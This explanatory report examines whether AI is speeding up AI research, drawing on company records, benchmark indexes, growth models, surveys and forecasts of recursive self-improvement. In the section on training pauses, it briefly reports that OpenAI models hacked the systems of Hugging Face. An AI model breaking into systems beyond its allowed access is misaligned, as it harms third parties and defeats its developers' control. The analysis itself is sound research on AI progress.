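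In November 2026, METR researchers Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues published an update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), they asked models to design new evaluations, and METR's staff considered none of them useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments, although some of their other abilities kept improving exponentially.

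One possible remedy is to train models on the verdicts of AI reviewers, which would provide a score for open-ended research. Kirgis and colleagues found that AI reviewers were better at spotting the weaknesses in a paper than agents were at fixing them. But both papers were bad, so the experiment could not show whether the reviewers would have recognised a good one. If they reject every paper, their verdicts are useless for training.

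Anthropic argues that open-ended judgement may matter less than it seems, because breakthroughs such as the Transformer come years apart and most progress consists of scaling something up, seeing what breaks and fixing it. If this is right, agents that are good at optimisation can already do much of the work that produces progress. Kirgis and colleagues accept that nobody knows how much of frontier AI development depends on open-ended research.

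Agents' success at optimisation is therefore good evidence that the cost of well-defined research work is falling, but weak evidence that they can take over the rest of research. Agents may still make each human breakthrough more valuable by quickly finding the easy improvements it makes possible. But as long as only people can make such breakthroughs, the pace of research will still depend on how often they make them.

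## What company records and capability trends show

Company records cover ordinary research as well as test tasks, and AI companies published many more of them in 2026. The records clearly show that AI now does a large part of the work. It is harder to tell whether this makes capabilities grow faster, and whether that growth keeps speeding up.

### What Anthropic and OpenAI report

Claude wrote more than 80 per cent of the code that Anthropic merged into its codebase in May 2026. The share was in the low single digits before the company released its coding agent, Claude Code, in February 2025. The figure counts lines in production that Anthropic can trace to Claude. The remaining lines include code that other software generated, so people typed less than a fifth of the total. Anthropic's leaders have put the share at 90 per cent or more, but they also count scripts and experimental code.

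The number of lines of code each engineer merged per day stayed flat from 2021 to 2024, then rose to eight times the 2024 level by the second quarter of 2026. If Claude wrote 80 per cent of the 2026 total, the other 20 per cent is still 1.6 times an engineer's whole output in 2024. Most of Claude's code has therefore added to the old output instead of replacing it.

In March 2026, Anthropic polled 130 people from its research teams. The median respondent estimated that they produced about four times as much with Claude Mythos Preview as they would have without any AI model, on projects they would have worked on anyway.

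In September, Anthropic added an R&D Automation Index, which uses a scale developed by Epoch AI. Raj explains in *AI is now building AI* that the scale runs from AL0, with no AI involvement, to AL5, where AI works with no person in the loop. At AL3, AI "collaborates" by doing large chunks of a task under close direction. At AL4, it "leads", completing most of the task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises. Claude led less than 1 per cent of Anthropic's AI R&D in February 2026 and 26 per cent in August. By August, more than 90 per cent of the work was at AL3 or above, but none was at AL5.

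According to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), Anthropic built the index by sampling about 15,000 tasks from its July 2026 work records, Slack messages and other documents, and sorting them into 542 categories at different levels of detail. Claude then investigated how staff carried out each kind of task, and a separate Claude model assigned the automation level. Anthropic calls the index a prototype and plans to publish it regularly, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* Outside evaluators could make the index more credible by rating a sample of the tasks independently.

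OpenAI has published figures on how much AI its researchers use. In July 2026 it announced that the share of research compute going to internal coding inference had grown 100-fold in six months, as quoted by Cunningham and colleagues. A share cannot exceed 100 per cent, so this one must have been below 1 per cent at the start of the year.

Simon Willison (2026), a software developer, describes an OpenAI chart of daily AI spending by the median researcher. Spending was close to zero in February, about $150 in June and roughly $600 by late August. Most of the rise came after late July. Willison guesses that this was when staff gained access to the model later released as GPT-6 Astra.

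| Company | Measure | Earlier value | Later value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Share of merged code written by Claude | low single digits (before February 2025) | over 80 per cent (May 2026) |
| Anthropic | Lines merged per engineer per day | 1 (2024, as the baseline) | 8 (second quarter of 2026) |
| Anthropic | Output compared with having no AI, as staff estimate it | – | about 4 times (March 2026) |
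| Anthropic | Share of AI R&D that Claude leads | under 1 per cent (February 2026) | 26 per cent (August 2026) |
| OpenAI | Share of research compute used for coding inference | 1 (early 2026, as the baseline) | 100 (July 2026) |
| OpenAI | Daily AI spending by the median researcher | near $0 (February 2026) | about $600 (late August 2026) |

### Why more AI work need not mean faster progress

Ghaffary, in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*, called the index the clearest indication yet that AI can help speed up the development of future models. But the index measures how much of the work Claude does, and that share can rise without the work getting faster.

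If researchers used to do 100 tasks and Claude now leads another 35 that nobody would have bothered with before, Claude's share is 26 per cent, even though it hasn't helped with any of the original 100. Anthropic gives a real example of such extra work, in which Claude made more than 800 fixes in April 2026 and cut one class of errors a thousandfold. The engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years to make them. But Anthropic lists the fixes among work that wouldn't have happened otherwise, so they did not bring the next model four years closer.

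Suppose instead that people used to do all the work Claude now leads, and that it no longer takes any of their time. If the 26 per cent is a share of working time, Amdahl's law limits the speed-up to 1.35 times. A much larger gain would have to come from the tasks on which Claude only collaborates.

The jump from under 1 to 26 per cent may also exaggerate how much changed between February and August. A task moves from AL3 to AL4 when Claude can do most of it from a single prompt, even if this saves the researcher only a few more minutes than before. One new model could move many tasks to AL4 at once. Epoch AI itself cautions that even a detailed list of AI research tasks would not be enough to monitor and forecast automation.

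The amount of code written is an even worse measure of the rate of progress. Programmers made about a billion commits (saved sets of changes) on the code-hosting site GitHub in 2025. By mid-2026 they were on course for 14 billion a year, but that doesn't mean the world's software was improving 14 times as fast. Anthropic says its own eightfold figure almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity.

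Even if engineers did write code eight times as fast, the effect on research would depend on the rest of their work. If coding had taken half their time and their other work still took as long as before, they would finish projects only 1.8 times as fast. Anthropic already has this problem. People cannot review code as quickly as Claude writes it, and staff now have far more ideas and prototypes than the company can pursue.

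Spending on AI measures an input to research, not the results. At $600 a day, the median OpenAI researcher would use about $150,000 worth of AI in a year of 250 working days. OpenAI presumably believes this help is worth the money, which is some evidence of its value. But the company could be wrong, or it could be giving its staff generous access while they find out what the agents are good for.

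Anthropic judges its overall speedup to be much more modest than its code figures. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) reports that the company's August Risk Report described internal research as significantly faster because of AI, but not yet twice as fast as it would be without AI. Anthropic shared some of the evidence behind such statements with METR for the *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, which examines the February report. This evidence consisted of unpublished results from Anthropic's monitoring for signs of acceleration.

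### The trend in capabilities

If AI is making research compound, models should eventually improve at a rising rate. The broadest check is the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines scores on more than 40 benchmarks (Clark 2026, *Import AI 458*). Epoch AI finds that the best score rose by about 15 points a year after April 2024, roughly 90 per cent faster than before. Its figures up to September 2026 give about 14 points a year.

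The speed-up in 2024 came most of a year before Claude Code, so coding agents cannot have started it. The pace has been fairly steady since then. Between GPT-5 in August 2025 and GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, AI went from a helpful tool to leading a quarter of Anthropic's research, but the top score rose at close to its usual pace, by 17 points or about 16 a year.

Naam relies on this pattern. He accepts that AI is already helping to improve AI but, as Noahpinion's *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?* summarises his argument, there is no sign yet that the rate of progress is accelerating. On this view, AI has raised researchers' output, but the rate of progress has not kept climbing.

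Anthropic points to a different measure, METR's time horizon, which has recently doubled about every four months instead of every seven. The three Claude models it gives as examples do not show growth getting steadily faster. Claude Opus 3 could do tasks that take people about four minutes in March 2024, Claude Sonnet 3.7 could do tasks of an hour and a half a year later, and Claude Opus 4.6 reached 12 hours a year after that. That is about four and a half doublings in the first year and three in the second. Three models from one company are a small sample, but the slower growth came in the year when coding agents became common.

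The release of Claude Mythos Preview in spring 2026 looked to many people like the start of an acceleration. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd thought it was too early to tell, because Mythos was a single data point and Anthropic might have achieved the jump in capabilities with an unusually large increase in training compute that it could not repeat.

METR's November report on Anthropic partly answers this objection. METR guesses there that AI caused about 80 per cent of the recent acceleration. In the passage that Noahpinion quotes, METR confidently rules out faster growth in training compute as the cause of the acceleration in late 2025.

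The report relies on unpublished data and on Anthropic's internal capabilities index, which uses the method of Epoch AI's public index but adds Anthropic's own benchmarks. Most of its hundreds of tests are private, and its scores are not comparable with those of the public index. The two indexes could easily diverge, because Anthropic's tests may concentrate on skills that it trains for, such as coding, and because a single company can improve faster than the frontier for a while by catching up with its rivals.

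METR's finding and Anthropic's August statement conflict less than they first seem to. Suppose the pace of progress rose from 1 to 2 and AI caused 80 per cent of the rise. Without AI, the pace would have been 1.2, so AI made overall progress about 1.7 times as fast.

AI's effect on algorithms alone would be larger. If algorithms supplied 40 per cent of the original progress and compute supplied the rest at an unchanged rate, the contribution of algorithms rose from 0.4 to 1.4. Without AI, it would have risen only to 0.6. AI would therefore have made algorithmic progress about 2.3 times as fast, somewhat more than Anthropic believed in August.

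### Reasons a steady trend could mislead

The ECI's steady rise is weaker evidence against acceleration than it looks, partly because a model released in September 2026 contains ideas and code from months earlier, when AI did much less of the work. We can therefore infer little from the trend so far about how strong the loop was in August. But the delay is only months, so if Claude's lead role in a quarter of the research matters, the models of 2027 should improve noticeably faster than 15 points a year.

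Rising difficulty could also hide AI's effect on research. If each improvement takes more effort than the last, AI may have prevented a slowdown. The economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas find that AI progress has accelerated, but that each unit of progress has required more research spending. They conclude that ideas in AI research are probably getting harder to find.

This explanation makes AI's contribution more impressive but adds little support for an explosion. The numbers of staff and chips were also growing quickly in those years. If AI labour, more people and more chips together only kept the pace steady, AI labour alone would not have been enough to raise it.

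Saturated tests are a more serious problem, because once a model scores near the maximum, further improvement hardly changes its score. On SWE-bench, which has models repair real software bugs, scores went from the low single digits to near the maximum in two years. On CORE-Bench, where models reproduce the results of published papers, they rose from about 20 per cent to the maximum in fifteen months. METR has had the same difficulty measuring time horizons, and could say only that Claude Mythos Preview's was at least 16 hours.

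The ECI partly avoids this by linking easier tests to harder ones, but it needs enough hard tests to separate the best models. Its units are also somewhat arbitrary. A point at the top of the scale may represent a bigger gain in useful research ability than a point lower down, so a straight line could conceal an acceleration. But nobody has ruled out that later points represent smaller gains, in which case the line could conceal a slowdown.

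### How fast algorithms have improved

The ECI combines the effects of better algorithms and larger training runs, but only the algorithms are part of the software loop. Cunningham and colleagues collect five estimates of how fast algorithmic efficiency grows, which range from 1.5-fold to tenfold a year. They also estimate that the ECI rises 4.5 points with each doubling of training compute (6.5 points for each increase by a factor of e).

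The table converts each estimate into ECI points on the assumption that better algorithms work like extra compute. It also gives the value of r if research effort triples every year, the growth rate Cunningham and colleagues assume.

| What the estimate covers | Growth in efficiency per year | ECI points per year from algorithms | r |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining at small scale | 1.5-fold | 2.6 | 0.4 |
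| Pretraining at frontier scale | 2.5-fold | 6.0 | 0.8 |
| Pretraining, 2024 estimate | 3-fold | 7.1 | 1.0 |
| All stages of training, 2025 estimate | 3.5-fold | 8.1 | 1.1 |
| All stages of training, 2026 estimate | 10-fold | 15.0 | 2.1 |

Training compute has grown four- to fivefold a year since 2010, and at that rate it would add 9 to 10.5 points a year to the ECI by itself. The tenfold estimate leaves no room for this contribution, because it would account for the entire rise in the ECI. If the ECI rises 15 points a year, algorithms would account for only the remaining 4.5 to 6. Efficiency would then grow only 2- to 2.5-fold a year, and r would be about 0.6 to 0.8.

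This check depends on compute figures, which are scarce for models released since 2024. If the compute behind the best models has only doubled each year, algorithms would have supplied 10.5 points and efficiency would have grown fivefold. The tenfold estimate also includes improvements after pretraining, which may not affect benchmarks the way extra compute does. An outsider therefore cannot tell from the ECI whether r is above or below 1.

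### What one ECI point would have to be worth

Cunningham and colleagues put these figures into their condition for self-sustaining acceleration. They set r at 1, because they assume that efficiency and effort both tripled each year, and they use the 6.5 points for the response of capabilities to algorithmic efficiency. The loop sustains itself if:

1 × (rise in research effort per ECI point) × 6.5 > 1

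Research effort therefore has to rise by more than 1 ÷ 6.5 = 0.154, or about 15 per cent, per point. A point is a small step, such as the one from Claude Opus 4.7 to Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic would meet the condition if switching from the first to the second raised its research effort by more than that.

At r = 1, each doubling of algorithmic efficiency takes twice as much effort as the last. Each doubling also adds 4.5 ECI points, which at the threshold rate provide exactly the extra effort needed for the next doubling.

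To estimate the actual rate, Cunningham and colleagues compare Claude Opus 4.8 with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out with Claude Code in February 2025 and scores 16 points lower. At that time, studies had not established that AI helped engineers at all. If AI now multiplies their effort by four, the average gain is about 9 per cent per point, because 1.09 to the power of 16 is roughly 4. At that rate, doubling efficiency raises effort by about 48 per cent, but a 100 per cent increase is needed. The loop's strength is (ln 4 ÷ 16) × 6.5, or 0.56.

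The threshold moves a good deal with r:

| r | Effort needed to keep the pace steady through the next doubling | Threshold per ECI point | Rise in effort needed over 16 points | Strength of the loop if effort rose fourfold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 2.7 times | 22 per cent | 34-fold | 0.39 |
| 1.0 | 2 times | 15 per cent | 12-fold | 0.56 |
| 1.4 | 1.6 times | 11 per cent | 6-fold | 0.79 |

Within this range, even a fourfold rise in effort is not enough to make the loop sustain itself. It would be enough if r were above about 1.8, as the tenfold estimate of algorithmic progress implies. That estimate fits badly with the ECI trend, but if it is right, the loop may already be sustaining itself.

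### Why the fourfold figure is probably too high

The fourfold figure comes from respondents' own estimates, and Anthropic thinks the true gain in March was somewhat lower. Many respondents may not have thought carefully about what the question meant. Developers in METR's first trial believed AI had made them faster, although it had slowed them down.

Research effort includes experiments as well as labour, so a fourfold rise in what people produce raises effort less than fourfold. If labour accounts for a third of research effort and the elasticity of substitution is 1, multiplying labour by four raises effort by a factor of only 1.6, or about 3 per cent per ECI point. This gives the loop a strength of 0.19 at r = 1.

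The comparison also mixes two models. The staff described their work with Mythos Preview, but the 16 points are the gap between Sonnet 3.7 and Opus 4.8. If Mythos Preview scores higher than Opus 4.8, the same fourfold gain is spread over more points.

METR's November estimate is the best reason to think the figure could be about right. If AI made algorithmic progress 2.3 times as fast, and λ is 0.6, research effort must have risen about fourfold. But this result depends on an index that outsiders cannot check, a guess about AI's share of the acceleration, and an assumed λ.

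A lower figure would bring Cunningham and colleagues closer to Naam, who thinks the loop would have to be five to ten times stronger to sustain itself. If effort had only doubled over the 16 points and r were 0.7, the loop's strength would be 0.2, so it would need to be five times stronger. With their own figures, it would need to be 1.8 times stronger. Much of the apparent disagreement could therefore come from r and the growth in effort, neither of which anybody has measured well.

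### Why the effect per point may be rising

The 9 per cent is an average over 16 points, and the recent points have probably contributed more than the early ones. As an invented example, if effort rose to 1.5 times its original level over the first ten points and to 4 times over the last six, the gain would be about 4 per cent per point in the first stretch and 16 per cent in the second. The average would still be 9 per cent, but the loop would already have crossed the threshold at r = 1.

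If effort only doubled overall, with a 20 per cent rise over the first ten points and the rest of the increase over the last six, the recent gain would be about 9 per cent per point. That is below the threshold even at r = 1.4. The conclusion therefore depends on both the size of the total gain and how much of it came recently.

Company records suggest that much of it did. Claude led almost none of Anthropic's research in February 2026, and OpenAI's researchers spent almost nothing on AI. On the most open-ended tasks, the share of Claude Code sessions that succeeded without correction rose by 50 percentage points in six months, to 76 per cent in May 2026. A Claude model judged the sessions, and changes in what staff asked Claude to do could have affected the result, but the increase is large.

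One can also estimate the same quantity from spending, without relying on staff opinions. In a simple version of their model, Cunningham and colleagues treat a better AI system as more copies of the old one. Older research on the trade-off between training and inference implies that one ECI point is worth about 15 to 30 per cent more copies. Multiplying this by the share of research spending that goes on inference gives the rise in total research effort per point.

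OpenAI's chart allows a very rough calculation. At METR's assumed wage of $150 an hour, a researcher costs $1,200 for an eight-hour day. If the company still spends $1 billion on research compute for every $700 million on salaries, as it did in 2024, experiments add about $1,700 to that daily cost. The $600 of AI use is then about 17 per cent of the total, and one ECI point adds 3 to 5 per cent to research effort, well below every threshold in the table.

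The true share could be lower, because OpenAI's researchers probably cost much more than $150 an hour, or higher, because a few heavy users of AI could raise the average well above the median. The position could also change quickly, as the median researcher's spending quadrupled between June and late August. If inference took half of the budget, one point would add 8 to 15 per cent, and the top of that range is about the threshold for r = 1.

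Two of the paper's co-authors, in a note for METR, call the calibration "very loose" and describe it as a first draft. It is more useful for identifying which numbers matter than for deciding which side of the threshold the industry is on. An error of about a factor of two in a poll or in an estimate of algorithmic progress changes the estimated strength of the loop more than several months of real progress might.

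### Training pauses and the data from late 2026

Two interruptions make the latest figures harder to interpret. According to Ghaffary, OpenAI disclosed that it had paused some training after finding that its models had hacked the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The August pause in reinforcement learning lasted two weeks. In late September, OpenAI announced a broader pause in training, evaluation and tool-using inference for its most capable models.

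A short pause barely affects the capability trend. If the ECI rises 15 points a year, a two-week pause sets it back about 0.6 points, less than the difference between many neighbouring models. A three-month delay to a leading model would leave a gap of nearly four points, which someone could mistake for a sign that the feedback loop had stopped speeding up progress.

The recovery could mislead in the opposite direction. People and AI agents can keep developing ideas and writing code while large training runs are paused. If the next model appears three months after the pause ends and contains six months of improvements, the ECI will seem to rise at twice its normal rate for that quarter, even though the loop is no stronger than before.

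The pauses affect records of AI use more directly. OpenAI's September restrictions covered inference as well as training, so spending per researcher could fall for reasons unrelated to the agents' usefulness. IT之家 notes that the published numbers in Anthropic's index would also be likely to shift if companies coordinate a slowdown, as Anthropic's chief executive has urged.

Estimates of r from this period need particular care because the usual comparison of growth rates is reliable only when efficiency grows fairly steadily. During a pause, researchers keep working but few finished models appear, so r looks too low, and then it looks too high when the delayed models arrive. Analysts can reduce the error by averaging over a period that includes both the pause and the recovery, but they would have to wait until well into 2027 to learn whether the loop had strengthened in the autumn of 2026.

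## What researchers report and forecast

People who build AI systems can see which parts of their work have sped up and which still slow them down. They are less able to judge whether the speed-up will cause further speed-ups, because nobody has yet worked in a laboratory where AI does all the research.

### The bottlenecks researchers name

For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) invited 182 researchers and interviewed 25 of them in August and September 2025. They found seven by searching for authors who had published on the subject, eight through conference workshops, and ten through professional contacts and earlier interviewees' recommendations. Of the 25, seven worked at frontier AI companies, four used to work at one, nine were at universities, and five worked elsewhere in industry or at non-profits.

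People with strong views on the subject were probably more likely to agree to be interviewed. To bring in other opinions, the team asked interviewees to suggest people who might disagree with them.

Compute came up as a possible limit in 11 interviews and data in five. Fifteen interviewees distinguished having research ideas from carrying them out, and many of them expected AI to have more trouble with the ideas. Two thought the real difficulty was telling good ideas from bad ones, since a model can produce any number of ideas. The agents that Kirgis and colleagues tested in 2026 failed similarly, starting with reasonable ideas and then misjudging the results.

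Most of the company researchers saw a fairly clear path to automated AI research through steady improvement, while the academics more often saw obstacles that would take a conceptual breakthrough to remove. Sixteen interviews contained technical doubts about explosive growth, but only two interviewees clearly dismissed the idea that AI could improve itself recursively. Twenty of the 25 interviewees counted the automation of AI research among the most severe and urgent AI risks. A researcher can consistently doubt explosive growth and still hold this view, because even a one-time jump in capabilities could come faster than governments and companies can adapt.

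The interviews cannot show how many people expect a one-time jump and how many expect lasting acceleration. Interviewees heard a definition of an intelligence explosion in which each AI system builds a better one faster than before, "resulting in exponential growth". But exponential growth has a constant percentage rate, so an interviewee could accept part of the definition without expecting progress to keep speeding up. The interviews also took place before AI began doing most of the coding at Anthropic, and some interviewees may have changed their minds since.

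### How much people think AI helps them

METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April 2026, including 87 software engineers, 71 researchers and 129 academics and PhD students. It asked about the value of their work as well as its speed, because people use AI for things they would not otherwise have bothered to do. Suppose someone spends a tenth of the week on a website that would have taken 30 times as long without AI, and AI doesn't speed up the rest of their work. By the speed measure, this person is 3.9 times as productive, even if the website is of little use.

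The median respondent reported working three times as fast. METR asked about value in three ways: how many months respondents would have needed to deliver last month's value without AI, how many copies of themselves, working without AI, their team would have to hire to replace them, and what fraction of the value they would have produced without it. The median answers ranged from 1.4 to 2 times the value produced without AI. METR designed the first and third questions to give about the same result, but they did not, so respondents evidently found such comparisons hard to make.

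There are good reasons to think the answers are too high. Only about 2 per cent of the people METR emailed responded, and they may be unusually interested in AI. About 70 per cent of participants were paid, which probably broadened the sample but may also have attracted people who wanted to finish quickly. METR's staff, who knew that developers in its first trial had misjudged their speed, reported the smallest gains of any group. METR also examined seven people who claimed at least a tenfold gain on two or more of the value questions. It could see public results from two, and was confident that both had overstated the gain.

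The survey also bears on acceleration. On one of the value questions, the median respondent put the gain from AI at 1.3 times in March 2025 and 2 times in March 2026, and expected 2.5 times in March 2027. If the ECI rises 15 points a year, these increases of 54 and 25 per cent amount to about 3 and 1.5 per cent per point, whereas Cunningham and colleagues' condition requires about 15 per cent. However, few respondents do frontier AI research, and people are unlikely to predict next year's productivity better than they judge this year's.

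Even an accurate measure of individual productivity would not show how much faster a company's research advances. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that in informal polls at Anthropic in October 2026, users of its best internal model put their productivity at about 12 times what it would be without AI. METR estimated that the pace of the company's progress had only about doubled.

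### Forecasts of a threefold acceleration

Few forecasts are directly about the pace of progress. In August 2025, METR (2025) published a pilot study, run with the Forecasting Research Institute, that surveyed eight AI experts and ten "superforecasters" (people with a record of unusually accurate predictions on general questions) about it. Most of the experts had done AI research, and all had some experience forecasting it.

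Effective compute combines progress from larger training runs and from better algorithms. A model that uses twice the compute of an older one, with algorithms that are twice as efficient, has four times the effective compute. METR asked experts and superforecasters how likely it was that effective compute would grow by as large a factor in some two-year period before 2029 as it did in the six years from 2018 to 2024. The median expert gave this a 20 per cent chance and the median superforecaster 8 per cent.

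Participants then had to suppose that AI systems outperformed human researchers at open-ended projects lasting a month. The superforecasters' median rose to 18 per cent, but the experts' barely changed, at 20.5 per cent. The experts may already have expected AI to become that good, or they may have thought that something else would limit progress. With eight experts, the small change could also reflect who happened to take part. They did think a threefold acceleration was more likely than not if an expert panel agreed that AI could replace human researchers. Some superforecasters remained much more sceptical.

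A "yes" to METR's question would not settle whether progress compounds, because a large one-time saving could also triple its pace for two years before fading. A low probability does not rule out an explosion either, because the two-year period would have to begin by the start of 2027, and an explosion could begin later.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* checked predictions that 169 people made in 2022 on 38 questions settled by mid-2025. Experts and superforecasters did about equally well, so past accuracy gives little reason to prefer either group's answer. Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) later found that most forecasts from the institute's larger panel of experts fell far short of what the leaders of AI companies were warning about. About half of the variation in the panel's forecasts came from disagreement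 between experts, and the other half from each expert's own uncertainty.

METR's November 2026 report changed several forecasts. Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project had expected an AI system able to take over AI research to arrive in about 2030, and Mowshowitz quotes him as now expecting it in 2027. All the group's forecasters think such a system will probably arrive in 2027 unless companies or governments deliberately slow development.

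Some of the closest followers of the subject had expected less acceleration. Lifland's colleague Daniel Kokotajlo had given benchmark trends about a 4 per cent chance of speeding up as they did. Mowshowitz writes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that Ryan Greenblatt, who proposed the comparison with slow corporations, had expected AI to speed up progress by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 in 2026.

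These errors are a reason to take fast outcomes more seriously, but the revised forecasts are not independent, because the same report was the largest single influence on the group. The report's central estimate also depends on how the benchmarks are analysed. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that different methods put Anthropic's acceleration anywhere from 1.1 to 2.9 times, and that including other companies' models lowers the estimate to 1.4 times. Forecasters who relied on a doubling would have to partly reverse their revisions if 1.4 proved closer to the truth.

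### An AI that builds its own successor

In *Import AI 455* (May 2026), Jack Clark estimated at least a 60 per cent chance that an AI system could plausibly build its own successor with no human involvement by the end of 2028. He put the chance at 30 per cent for 2027, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic co-founder maps out how recursive AI improvement could outpace the humans*.

Clark's forecast covers who does the research but not how fast it progresses. If r, the returns to research, is below 1, the forecast could come true even as progress slows.

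Clark's wording also sets no limit on cost. Cunningham and colleagues count AI research as automatable only if AI can make improvements at least as good as people's for the same money. A system that could build its successor, but at ten times the cost of a human team, would fit Clark's description without making research cheaper.

Research can speed up before it is fully automated. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that Anthropic's pace had roughly doubled, even though its staff told METR that research there advances mainly with AI assistance and not through fully autonomous work.

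In October, Clark wrote that he now thought full recursive self-improvement was more likely to become possible in 2027 than in 2028. NDTV's *AI Could Start Improving Itself By 2027* (2026) attributes the change partly to mathematical results that looked creative and partly to TasteVal, a test of how well models choose experiments and interpret the results. The test compared models with 24 human experts on eight problems from AI development. The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, beat the human baseline at about a thirtieth of the experts' average cost per attempt.

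Exame's *IA pode começar a melhorar a si mesma antes do esperado* (2026) adds that Opus 5.5 had a "compute multiplier" of 2.3, meaning it matched the human result with less than half the experiment compute. By this measure, the efficiency of the best models had doubled about every three months since December 2025. If the gain carries over to frontier research, a fixed stock of chips would limit AI systems doing research less than it limits human researchers.

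But the quality of the final results showed no such acceleration, with a doubling time of nearly 15 months. People also chose the problems, favouring ones with quick, easily checked results, and no model had to train a new AI system. TasteVal is therefore good evidence that AI is getting better at a part of research that many of the 25 interviewees expected to be hard, but much weaker evidence of when AI could do the whole job.

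### The joint judgement of Chan and colleagues

Chan and 21 co-authors, including Clark, come closest to a joint statement by the field. In September 2026 they wrote that AI is on track to automate most AI research within a few years, and that people should take seriously the possibility of full automation in that time. They are more cautious about an explosion. They see a coherent path to one through software alone, consistent with the existing evidence, but don't say how probable it is.

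Some researchers think diminishing returns would not prevent an explosion, though they warn that the finding depends on limited data and simplified models. They consider the evidence on compute mixed and say nobody has data on which tasks will stay hard to automate.

Data could also become scarce. The supply of internet text is growing too slowly to support even the current pace of progress after 2028. In mathematics and programming, models can learn from their own attempts instead, because a computer can quickly check whether an attempt worked. AI agents can test many changes to AI systems in the same way, whereas progress in biology may depend on slow and expensive experiments.

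Chan and colleagues also state that the gains from automation have not yet reached the level needed for an explosion, but that newer systems are probably getting close. They take this from Cunningham and colleagues' calculation, and their view of diminishing returns relies heavily on Ho and Whitfill's estimates of r. The statement should therefore not count as additional evidence that r exceeds 1, but it is valuable because it shows that people from rival companies, universities and policy institutes agree on what is known.

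### Inside knowledge and vested interests

Four of the 22 authors list an affiliation with OpenAI, Anthropic or Microsoft. AI companies benefit from the belief that their systems will soon improve themselves, because it helps them raise money and hire researchers. But the authors also ask governments to consider compulsory reporting, outside evaluation and limits on how fast companies scale up automated research. Those measures would be costly for these companies, which makes it harder to dismiss the authors' concern as marketing.

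Academics face pressure in the other direction. One PhD student told Field and colleagues that anyone who raises the idea of an intelligence explosion at a university risks being "derided for being a bit of a crackpot". Company researchers replied that they had seen earlier objections to rapid progress proved false. Some added that firm believers tend to leave universities for the companies, which may explain part of the difference in views between the two groups. The four former company researchers had mixed views on the path to automation, so experience inside a company evidently doesn't lead everyone to the same conclusion. Four people are too few to settle the matter, however.

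Outside evaluators with access to company data could avoid some of these problems. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) shows the current limits of this approach. Anthropic, which was preparing to sell shares to the public at the time, let METR examine sensitive data and draw its own conclusions, but removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Readers therefore have to trust METR's judgement on the points that matter most. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports that Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of the company, accepted that the removals make the work harder to check, and said that publishing the details could help other developers go faster.

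One of those points is whether the acceleration will last. METR saw no evidence of a major bottleneck in algorithms, compute or data over the next 12 months. But Infobae reports that METR's understanding of the possible bottlenecks changed several times during the assessment, and that METR has no confidence in this conclusion.

Optimistic and sceptical experts alike told Field and colleagues that coming up with good ideas would be harder for AI than carrying them out. Their agreement on this deserves more weight than either side's view of an explosion, because they knew the work at first hand and had little to gain from agreeing.

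## Measurements that would tell the outcomes apart

Companies could help tell the outcomes apart by measuring how long each doubling of algorithmic efficiency takes when the stock of chips stays the same. The doubling times should shrink if the feedback from better AI to faster research is strong enough to sustain itself, stay equal if it is exactly at that threshold, and grow if the feedback fades or AI has only cut the cost of research once.

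Both paths below start with a doubling that takes 4.5 months, the starting figure Chan and colleagues used. On the accelerating path, each doubling takes 0.76 times as long as the one before, as in their calculation. On the fading path, each takes 1.52 times as long, which matches the earlier example with λ = 0.6 and β = 1.2.

| Path | First four doublings, in months | Total, in months | Rise in efficiency after 6 months | After 12 months | After 18 months |
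|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accelerating | 4.5, 3.4, 2.6, 2.0 | 12.5 | 2.6-fold | 13-fold | about 3,400-fold |
| Steady | 4.5, 4.5, 4.5, 4.5 | 18 | 2.5-fold | 6.3-fold | 16-fold |
| Fading | 4.5, 6.8, 10.4, 15.8 | 37.5 | 2.4-fold | 4.2-fold | 6.4-fold |

A minimum generation time would make the 3,400-fold rise much smaller, but the accelerating path would still be far ahead by then.

### Why the first year is a poor guide

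After six months, the three paths are within about 10 per cent of each other. After a year, the fastest is about three times as high as the slowest, but published estimates of yearly efficiency growth differ by more than that, ranging from 1.5-fold to tenfold.

Small errors in dating also matter. On the accelerating path, the first doubling takes 4.5 months and the second takes 3.4. If an analyst dates the end of the first a month too early, the two seem to take 3.5 and 4.4 months, and progress appears to be slowing. By the fourth doubling, an error of a month no longer matters much, because the paths are at least five months apart.

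A one-time gain looks like an acceleration while it is arriving. Suppose doublings took nine months before automation, and staff need about a year to learn to use AI agents well. Successive doublings might then take 9, 6.5 and 4.5 months. Anyone who extended that series would predict an explosion, even though the gain might already be complete. Only the doublings after staff have learned to use the agents show whether the pace keeps rising.

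An analyst also can't tell a one-time saving from fading feedback by doubling times alone, and has to know how research effort changed as well. The fading path in the table could come from AI systems that do all the research with an r of 0.5, or from a fixed amount of research effort with no feedback if β is 0.6.

No leading company keeps its compute fixed. A fading feedback loop would produce steady doubling times while staff and chips grow quickly, so analysts need to measure the growth of each input and subtract its effect.

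### The data that would help

Cunningham and colleagues say the strength of the loop is arguably the most important thing to estimate, and they list the figures companies could release to make this possible. The first is the split of research spending among people, experiments and the inference compute that runs AI researchers. This split affects r because growth in research effort is the average growth of these inputs, weighted by their shares of spending.

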